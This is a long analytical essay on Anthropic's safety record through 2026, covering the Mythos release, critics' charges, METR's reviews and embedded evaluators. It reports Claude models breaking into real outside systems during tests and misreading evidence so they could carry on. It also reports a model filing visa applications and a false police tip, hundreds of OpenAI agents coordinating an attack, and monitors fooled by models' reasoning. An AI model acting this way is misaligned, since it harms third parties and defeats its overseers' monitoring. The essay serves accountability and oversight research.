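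The danger was harder to judge from outside. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them. Attackers can do a lot of harm with flaws that others have already found, because many users are slow to install fixes. There is therefore good reason for caution about the general release of a model that is mainly better at exploiting flaws. Such a model is less useful to defenders looking for flaws to fix. Public evidence alone couldn't settle how dangerous the model looked to people with full access.

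Nobody outside Anthropic can say how much revenue it gave up. A restricted launch also has commercial advantages, since it advertises the model's power and brings in large organisations as early users. A company that is short of computing power might want to limit access anyway.

In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits. Amodei dates Anthropic's first such models to eight months earlier, and the company kept them from the public for the first four of those months. If both claims are right, the delay used up about half of Anthropic's lead over Z.ai in this one skill. Z.ai had no published safety framework in July, so Anthropic's restraint could give defenders a head start but couldn't keep the ability from attackers for long.

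The delay is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do without a lead. Zarkesh, who worked there at the time, writes that he was disturbed by how high the bar seemed for decisions that risked putting the company behind. The delay is consistent with his account, because Anthropic could give up part of a several-month lead and still be ahead.

It is unclear whether any rival copied the staged release. A convincing example would be a company that had a model ready to sell but gave it to defenders first and delayed its release to other customers. OpenAI's pause in August doesn't qualify because it was a pause in training. Limited early access is common in the software industry, so a rival's restricted launch would be weak evidence of Anthropic's influence unless the rival cited safety and waited for particular safeguards.

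### Calvin's list

On 19 October, Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, said Anthropic's response to the backlash over a leaked draft bill was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. Mowshowitz sums up Calvin's underlying question as "what even is Anthropic?" The table sorts the nine actions by what outsiders can check. The motives in its last column are inferences from Anthropic's commercial position.

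| What Calvin listed | What an outsider can verify | Likely commercial motive |
|---|---|---|
| A team to design its own chips | That it exists, since Amodei defended it | Cheaper computing |
| Computing deals worth $500 billion | Mostly, from announcements and financial filings | Capacity to train and sell models |
| Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks | Very little without internal records | Faster research |
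| Heavy use of computing power to speed up AI research | Very little without internal records | Faster research |
| Version 3 of the RSP, without the promise to pause | The full text | Freedom to keep up with rivals |
| A weaker second framework, with no binding rules on internal use | The full text | Fewer legal obligations |
| A letter to Congress that blamed hacking incidents on a misconfiguration | The wording, but not what caused the incidents | Protecting its reputation |
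| The remark that "you can't do safety from second place" | The wording | Justifying its lead |
| A draft federal bill that would override parts of state law | The text, since the leak | Fewer and more uniform rules |

Amodei called the first four ordinary business and noted that they came before his September essay on slowing the industry down. He defended the two frameworks as necessary for flexibility. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the last three better and took responsibility for them. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei doesn't regard this error rate as obviously too high, because a company that never made such mistakes would be too cautious.

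Criticism seems to have changed what Anthropic says more easily than how it does business. The three items Amodei conceded were all things Anthropic had said or written that outsiders could read, and the company had already walked back the letter. He conceded nothing on chips, computing deals or the automation of research, which have much more influence on how fast AI advances.

His defence of the first four items is reasonable but incomplete. A company can't stay at the frontier without enormous computing power, so anyone who accepts the strategy has to accept most of its consequences. It is also consistent to want a limit on the pace of AI development for every company and to keep up with competitors until there is one. But by its own account Anthropic is among the leaders, where it helps to set that pace.

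The second framework on Calvin's list may be a case of rivals following Anthropic to a lower standard. Calvin said that Anthropic was the first company to supplement its main safety policy with a weaker document of this kind. OpenAI's second document followed in May 2026, though the resemblance may be due to the laws behind both documents rather than copying.

### Amodei's list

Amodei's list covers roughly the previous year. Some entries are single decisions and others are policies that the company kept up throughout.

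| What Amodei listed | What an outsider can verify | Possible commercial motive |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying Mythos | The restriction and the June release, but not the danger or the lost revenue | Publicity and ties with large partners |
| Strict biological safeguards | How they treat a user's requests, but not the attacks Anthropic says it blocked | Avoiding blame for a disaster |
| Support for SB 53, a Californian AI safety law, and other state laws | Public support, but little of the private lobbying | Rules that also bind rivals |
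| The essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* | The full text | Influence over future rules |
| The dispute with the Pentagon | The public part of it | Popularity with consumers |
| Support for export controls | Its public position | Slower Chinese competitors |
| Refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies | The policy, but not the lost sales | Making it harder to copy Claude |
| Long risk reports and system cards | What they contain, but not what they omit | Reassuring customers and recruits |
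| A 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund | Probably the transfer itself, from financial filings | Goodwill before selling shares to the public |

All of these decisions have a possible commercial motive, so finding one doesn't discredit any of them. Mowshowitz doesn't regard any of the decisions as a "nefarious scheme". It matters more whether Anthropic lost more than it gained, and outsiders mostly can't work that out. The essay and the support for export controls are easy to verify, but neither directly required Anthropic to give up a product or a customer. The delay and the refused sales were probably more expensive, but only Anthropic knows by how much.

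Anthropic's record of supporting state laws is mixed. Amodei said that Anthropic backed SB 53 when doing so was politically perilous, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) says that Anthropic refused to back an earlier Californian bill, from 2024, until lawmakers had removed key provisions. The company may have become more willing to support regulation between the two bills. It may also have preferred a law that required things it already did, such as publishing a safety framework.

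Two entries include evidence about competitors, and both times it counts against the race to the top. Amodei said that rivals sometimes promote their own products by pointing out how strict Anthropic's biological safeguards are. Some customers therefore give competitors a reason to be less strict, although other developers have adopted their own filters. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has stopped supporting export controls, while Anthropic still supports them. Neither fact shows that the theory fails in general, because recruits and regulators may reward decisions that customers dislike.

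### The criticism of November 2026

A month later, the criticism became broader and angrier. Anthropic began selling shares to the public on 19 November and raised more than $81 billion, a record, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The day before, a coalition had published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. They also say that the company uses "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public, although it has quietly weakened its pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation.

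The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised the statement. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the center said it had joined "a rare coalition", but a few days later it wrote in its newsletter that it had led the effort. By 24 November the statement had more than 1,000 signatories, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel economist Oliver Hart, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, Tegmark and Soares. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed it.

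*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists the charges in the Center's announcement: that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement but presents it to investors as a core advantage, that it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The second charge is accurate, but the word "quietly" is unfair to the February change, which Anthropic announced openly. It better describes the May 2025 change to the security standard. Anthropic's own documents support the first charge. The Future of Life Institute cites the company's share-sale filing, which disclosed that Claude writes over 90% of its own code and that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress. Companies selling shares must disclose such matters to investors, so doing so is not the same as boasting. *Inside Anthropic's culture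 clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the prospectus also warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Still, Anthropic expects such acceleration in progress soon and is continuing anyway, which is much of what the signatories accuse it of.

On the day of the share sale, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. They included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company over safety in September. Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who had warned against relying on a race to the top, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

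Soares published his article the same day, under the name So8res. He argued that Anthropic doesn't behave sensibly even by the standards of its leaders' worldview, and that its public communication is "slimy". His main example was a television interview in September, in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Soares says Amodei instead talked about Coxon's resignation and insisted that Coxon's concerns weren't primarily about Anthropic. Coxon rejected that description almost at once. According to Soares, the closest Amodei came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

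Hubinger had been much blunter in 2026. The Future of Life Institute quotes him as saying that Anthropic earnestly believes AI could kill everyone, and that he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Although people at one company can disagree about such a number, Amodei expects the public and legislators to respond to what Anthropic tells them about risk. They can't respond sensibly if its chief executive and senior researchers tell them very different things.

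An Anthropic spokesperson restated the "race to the top" strategy to Nolan and said that "we remain true to our vision". This does not answer the individual charges. Amodei gives a more substantial argument in his November essay. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models. If he is right, who leads and how they behave matters a great deal. Critics such as Zarkesh would still object that Anthropic's lead speeds up the whole field.

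The criticism may have played a part in Anthropic's decision to pause general releases twelve days after the statement, though the company gave a different reason.

### Whether criticism punishes openness

A company that publishes more about its risks gives critics more to criticize. If critics then judge companies by the number of faults they have read about, other developers will learn to publish less. This would especially damage the race to the top, which relies on openness.

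Suppose two companies have ten faults each, and one discloses eight of them while the other discloses two. Critics who count only the disclosed faults will conclude that the more open company is four times as bad. If they also find out which questions each company has left unanswered, and count each one as a fault, much as Grossman's buyers would, both companies score ten. Disclosing a fault then doesn't worsen a company's score, and the company can improve its score only by fixing faults.

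Much of the case against Anthropic comes from its own policies, essays and filings, but this openness has not always made it the main target. Fortune (2026) reported in September that researchers who left AI companies with public warnings had mostly criticised OpenAI, and that Anthropic had largely avoided such rebukes. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized" what was at stake, whereas Anthropic's staff understood the risks but felt locked in a race.

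The coalition gave a different reason for singling out Anthropic. The statement's introduction says that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but that Anthropic "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company" and uses that reputation for commercial and political ends. This is a good answer to the complaint about unfairness, because a company that asks for credit for being safer should expect people to check whether it has earned that credit.

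It is a weaker answer to the worry about incentives. A company can escape a charge of hypocrisy by promising less, which is usually easier than behaving better. A competitor watching the reaction to Anthropic might reasonably decide never to call itself a safety company. The Future of Life Institute's judgements could encourage that decision. In July, the institute's reviewers graded Anthropic's safety framework above those of its main rivals. In November, Tegmark, the institute's chair, called Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies". The judgements are compatible, because the grade was for a framework and Tegmark was condemning the pursuit of self-improving AI, but the better grade did little to protect Anthropic's reputation.

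How much this matters depends on how specific the criticism is. The statement urges people to reject Anthropic's attempt to gain power, but names no practice that would satisfy the signatories, who would struggle to agree on one. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything", and some of them want AI developed faster. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, was more specific, calling on Anthropic to stop its drive for recursive self-improvement at once and to push for binding laws that would make its competitors do the same.

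Calvin's list is more useful to anyone who wants companies to compete on safety, because most of its items can also be asked of other developers. OpenAI and Google could also say what share of their AI research their models lead, how much computing power they use to speed up that research, and which binding rules cover the models they use internally. If critics pressed every company for those answers and treated a refusal as a bad sign, Anthropic would have less reason to regret publishing its own.

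## Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and incidents

METR published its first full review of an Anthropic risk assessment in October 2025 and found most of the argument convincing. A year later, it accepted Anthropic's conclusion about newer models but thought the argument for it was inadequate. Between the two reviews, Anthropic learned that its models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. Reviewers with access to unpublished evidence can find problems that other critics can't, but they depend on the company for that access.

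### The pilot report of October 2025

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) asked whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might take harmful actions on their own that contributed to a later catastrophe. They concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". They wrote the report as practice for obligations that the Responsible Scaling Policy might one day impose. An internal team and METR reviewed it.

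The argument covered nine ways a model could commit sabotage, such as hiding flaws in code to help its successors. It rested on three general claims about Opus 4: the model was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, it couldn't reliably hide evidence of its actions on such tasks, and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review and sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests. It interviewed key employees and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle on the report. It also had Anthropic fill in a checklist confirming the assumptions that mattered most to METR's assessment, but could not publish the answers.

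Anthropic decided what to remove from the public version of its report, but it asked METR to comment publicly on those decisions. METR found the redactions small, clearly marked and reasonable. Readers can't tell whether the missing text would change their minds, so it helps to hear from someone who has read it. The only redactions that mattered to METR's view concerned how much Anthropic's models differed in capability. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic described in the public version what kind of information it had shared on this point, but kept the figures private.

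The review also improved the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic's revisions, the final version listed 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, some of them new. METR's main remaining disagreement was about "instinctual" misaligned reasoning, in which Opus 4 might act on a bad motive without stating it in its written reasoning. If Opus 4 could do this, Anthropic was too confident that it could catch misbehaviour by reading what the model wrote. METR considered such reasoning unlikely in practice and agreed that the risk was very low.

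### The reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's next sabotage report, dated 11 February 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) published two reviews in March, one of the original report and one of a revised version it received on 3 March. Anthropic again gave METR an unredacted copy. METR also used its own measurements of the length of tasks the model could complete and preliminary results from tests it had not released, so some of its evidence did not come from Anthropic.

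In May, METR reviewed a section of the first Risk Report that the new policy required. In that section, Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field was very low, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) thought the survey was weak evidence, because the sample was small, the possible answers were too coarse and people are bad at judging such things. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". More importantly, its argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating it completely.

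METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence from after Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. In its updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR considered Anthropic's planned changes but still judged the conclusion inadequately supported.

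Saying only that METR agrees with Anthropic would be misleading, because Anthropic reached the right answer by a method that might well give the wrong one for a more capable model. Evidence from after a release is also a poor substitute for a good argument beforehand, since by then the model is already in use.

Anthropic had more control over a shorter assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. METR (2026) did it unpaid before the model's release in September, using scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten business days of access to the model. METR drafted a summary for Anthropic's system card, and Anthropic could edit it. METR approved the final wording, but readers can't tell how the first draft differed.

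### The August 2026 Risk Report

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in its second Risk Report, which covered February to July. According to a blog post about the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company also raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had previously missed. The public learned of the gap from Anthropic, even though outsiders can test those classifiers more easily than almost any other safeguard.

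Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses other uncomfortable disclosures, which a company that wanted only to look good would have left out. In one case, agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions. In another, Anthropic had directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production training run.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to have strong abilities to do harm covertly. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that its tests had missed severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere. If a model did have such a flaw, the company thought its safeguards were "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It acknowledged that its models might be better at hiding things, or at recognising tests, than it believed.

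### METR's review of 20 October

METR read only Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), and described the review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the text, but it did neither. METR made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but did not alter any conclusion.

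METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate the risk as low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training worked well. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

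This verdict is less reassuring than "low" suggests, because METR relied mostly on the models' limited capabilities, the layer of protection that weakens as new models improve. The pilot report had also relied on limited capabilities, arguing that Opus 4 often failed at tasks lasting more than tens of minutes. By summer 2026, Anthropic was studying security tests in which Claude had worked for 10 to 34 hours at a time. Working longer doesn't necessarily mean working reliably, but the pilot report's argument no longer applies in its original form. If METR is right about the other layers, Anthropic needs better evidence for them before its models become capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

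The finding about monitoring is the best example in these reviews of what outside access can add. Anyone could have criticised the public report's reasoning, but only a reader of the internal version could learn that the missing examples pointed in a worrying direction. Still, METR had seen more for the pilot, when it could question employees and inspect sample data. It therefore gave the more capable models a thinner review. METR attributed this to the timing, since it had agreed to do the work before Anthropic promised evaluators wider access, and it expected later reviews to have different terms. (In November, after receiving that wider access for a different section, METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but it thought the models might have crossed an early warning threshold.)

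An unused veto still matters, because the public might never hear of a blocked review. Readers can't assume that the published reviews are typical unless they know how many METR wrote. But Anthropic let METR publish a harsh judgement it could have blocked, which is better evidence of openness than allowing a favourable review would have been.

A more basic difficulty with checking a Risk Report is that AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that someone could cleanly verify or falsify. Ajeya Cotra, who helped write METR's inquiry into OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, pointed this out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). An accountant can check whether a company has the cash it reports, but a reviewer has no settled way to measure whether the risk from a model is "low". The company may also have trained the model in ways that improve its results on alignment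 tests without making it safer. Cotra thinks auditing is valuable but worries that people talk about it as if the science were further along than it is.

### Three incidents, then a fourth

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that the company had checked 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real systems.

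An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests for Anthropic. In each one, a model had to break into a fictional target and was told it had no internet access. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test machines connected to the internet. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, all running without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public products. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the search and contacted the three organisations four days later.

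Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure. It managed to reach two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed the intrusion, so it could probably have kept quiet without anyone finding out. But it looked for incidents only after OpenAI's announcement, although the earliest of the three dated from April.

In August, while assembling transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that should have been included in the first search. The set included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 September and explained that it had left these transcripts out because the first search was rushed and relied on AI agents.

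The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as in July. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

This is reassuring, but four cases are too few to show how many incidents such a search misses. A search that missed 30% of incidents would still find all four known ones about 24% of the time. The second stage also relied on Claude's judgement of other Claude models. In a separate experiment, Anthropic found that one kind of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. METR had warned about overconfidence in monitoring a year earlier, though for a different reason and about an older model.

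### How Anthropic's explanation changed

The September assessment revised more than the number of incidents.

| | Anthropic's account in July | Anthropic's account in September |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the problem | Closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure | Misalignment as well as a misconfiguration |
| Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation | A mistake, based on what it had been told | Biased reasoning, despite clear evidence that the internet was real |
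| The research model's decision to stop | Grounds for cautious optimism | Possibly luck, since it carried on in most reruns |

To test the July explanation, Anthropic restarted the models partway through the incidents and changed what they saw. Giving Mythos 5 clearer evidence that it was not in a simulation had little effect on its actions until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

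Anthropic concluded that the models had shown two kinds of misalignment: they tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they were willing to do harm to finish a task. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the task or had tried to conceal their actions. It also admitted that its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong, because they were based only on what Claude had written. Its pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment this severe.

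*OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that in August members of Congress demanded urgent action to understand and prevent such incidents. Anthropic gave Congress the more comfortable explanation in a letter, attributing the incidents to the misconfiguration and not to "misaligned goals". It later walked the letter back. The letter is on Calvin's list of failings, which Mowshowitz reprinted.

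The wording was partly right, since the incidents would not have happened without the misconfiguration, and even the September assessment found no goals beyond the assigned tasks. But a legislator who read the letter could easily conclude that better network settings would solve the problem. That is a serious failing for a company whose strategy relies on helping the public and legislators understand the risks. The company's own later research corrected its message, which an outside reviewer would have had trouble doing without the transcripts.

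### The UK institute's test and the October disclosures

A separate case shows that the misconfiguration was not a complete explanation. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's security tests. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access for that test.

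XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were being evaluated. In its September assessment, Anthropic favoured the training explanation. When it recreated the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about applying the result to the real world.

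The disagreement matters because an improvement that comes from training makes users safer too, while one that comes from models recognising tests may not extend to their behaviour outside tests. The company has an obvious reason to prefer the first explanation, but an outside body that runs its own experiments can keep the second under consideration.

In late September, Anthropic discovered more incidents. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website, one in May and the rest in August. A model had also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The State Department said it had processed none of the applications and that the model had not compromised its systems.

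At least the May application came before the search of 481 million transcripts. Anthropic may have considered it less severe than a break-in, which would fit its statement that it had found nothing comparable. But the episode shows how much can depend on a company's own definition of an incident. The White House responded that notifying the government about incidents was "not optional" for any AI company, but named no penalty for not doing so.

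### What outside review added

METR's largest contribution to finding the incidents was indirect. The fourth incident came to light because Anthropic had to prepare its records for outside review, before METR had started its inquiry. Company accountants see the same effect, as people who expect an audit tend to find some of the errors themselves. Counting only the faults an evaluator discovers therefore understates its usefulness.

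METR's document reviews added corrections, a judgement about the redactions and, in October, a warning about unpublished evidence. Most of the facts still came from Anthropic's own reporting. An evaluator that reads a Risk Report can say whether the evidence supports the conclusion, but it will probably miss incidents that the company overlooked or left out. To find those, it needs to choose which records to examine.

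The agreement for METR's inquiry into the Claude incidents partly addressed this. Anthropic promised access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowed its employees to share confidential information. The initial agreement ran for eight weeks, and the two sides could extend it.

SE Gyges doubts that METR could be a meaningful check on Anthropic even with good access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, lacks real independence and has only as much authority as Anthropic gives it. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties would often have to withdraw from an audit.

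The strongest criticism is that METR lacks authority. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and again in October, but it couldn't require better evidence before Anthropic released another model. The concern about METR's independence is harder to assess. Its judgements became harsher over the year, which would be surprising if it mainly wanted to please its friends, but nobody knows what an evaluator without such ties would have written about the same documents.

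### Whether rivals accepted similar reviews

OpenAI had accepted a form of outside review from METR before Anthropic's pilot. When METR evaluated GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, it used a similar checklist to confirm assumptions about the model. Anthropic's pilot went further because METR reviewed a full argument about risk and commented on the redactions.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI then took part in a joint exercise in which METR assessed whether AI agents used inside the companies might escape their developers' control. METR published the results in May as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It said that, except where noted, no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. xAI, whose safety framework had the lowest grade of the five main American developers, did not take part.

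The companies' participation in METR's review is better evidence that they match each other in practice than a published framework, because they had to give an outsider information about their internal use of AI. Anthropic's pilot may have encouraged them by showing that a developer could go through a public review without serious harm. But METR also made it easier for each company to agree by organising the exercise and assessing all four over the same month. A joint review removes much of the risk that a company that goes first will look worse than rivals that disclose nothing. If that persuaded Google and Meta, METR's coordination mattered more than Anthropic's example.

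OpenAI's Hugging Face incident led to a much deeper inquiry. OpenAI published its own technical report in August, and METR published its findings with help from researchers at Redwood. One of them was Greenblatt, who had criticised Anthropic's security footnote in 2025. Mowshowitz compared the two reports on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026). He found one important new fact in OpenAI's report and little reflection on the company's decisions or safety culture.

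METR's inquiry changed the public's understanding of the attack. About 1,200 agents had found a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack, often to help other agents, although OpenAI had given each one its own task. These details matter for safety because a company will design different defences if it expects hundreds of agents to cooperate rather than one to misbehave. METR's outside review added more here than in any of its reviews of Anthropic's documents.

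Anthropic followed OpenAI's lead on incidents. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, and METR's report on OpenAI came out before Anthropic announced that it had signed its own agreement. Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing and urged other developers to search their records. This was a kind of race to the top, but it began with a failure that had harmed another company, and competition for recruits or customers played little visible part.

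## Evaluators placed inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until autumn 2026, METR's reviews of Anthropic relied largely on documents that the company had written or chosen. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer let outside evaluators work inside the company, with ongoing access close to an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company kept its commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei presented this as the first of three steps towards slowing AI development. The other two need agreements between companies and between governments, but Anthropic could take this one alone and promised to do so immediately.

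In *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic promised the evaluators would stay permanently, have the same access as its own risk-assessment teams, and publish their findings without the company's editorial control.

### Why outsiders would need to be inside

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders have usually tested models too late. Until recently, they often received only the finished version, shortly before its public release. By then, a misaligned model used inside the company might already have started running copies of itself without permission, or tampered with its successor. Apollo's main example is OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development than outsiders normally test. Much of the risk also depends on company procedures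 that testing the model can't reveal, such as whether monitors cover every place where it runs. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test.

Two short projects support the argument. METR's *Updates* record that in March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which also found new weaknesses. Nobody could have found these flaws by reading a Risk Report or testing a public model.

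Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the bank supervisors whom regulators station inside the largest banks. The comparison is accurate about access, since both see the institution's daily business as well as its reports, but misleading about power. A bank examiner works for the government, and the bank can't dismiss her. American examiners keep most of their findings confidential, which is tolerable because they can make a bank change its conduct. Embedded evaluators can't make Anthropic do anything, so they depend mainly on what they can tell the public.

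### Anthropic's terms

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR was the first organisation to receive employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and had begun talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encouraged its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. It doesn't pay METR for the work.

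According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA, Anthropic can't veto a METR report. But it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that the two agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged communications and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. These terms are a clear improvement on those for METR's review of 20 October, which Anthropic could have blocked.

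Anthropic may also have expected a commercial benefit. IT之家 reports that in the same week, much of the company's presentation to potential investors was about its safety measures. A company that wants credit for being careful has a reason to let in outside evaluators if it expects them to confirm that it is.

### METR's findings of 5 November

METR published two documents on 5 November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The other reviewed the section of the August Risk Report on the same subject.

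Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the work between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. The work therefore began a month before Amodei's public promise.

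METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Its main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

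The result depends on the method of analysis. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but was very unsure.

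Anthropic's policy treats a doubling as a sign that AI may be starting to automate AI research. In its review of the Risk Report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

By a rough calculation, if progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate, just below a doubling. With the same share, AI alone has raised it to 1.24 times the old rate if progress is 1.3 times as fast, and to 2.6 times if progress is three times as fast. METR's range therefore includes values above and below a doubling, and its October figures don't settle what was true in July.

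METR's access also revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote internally. In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

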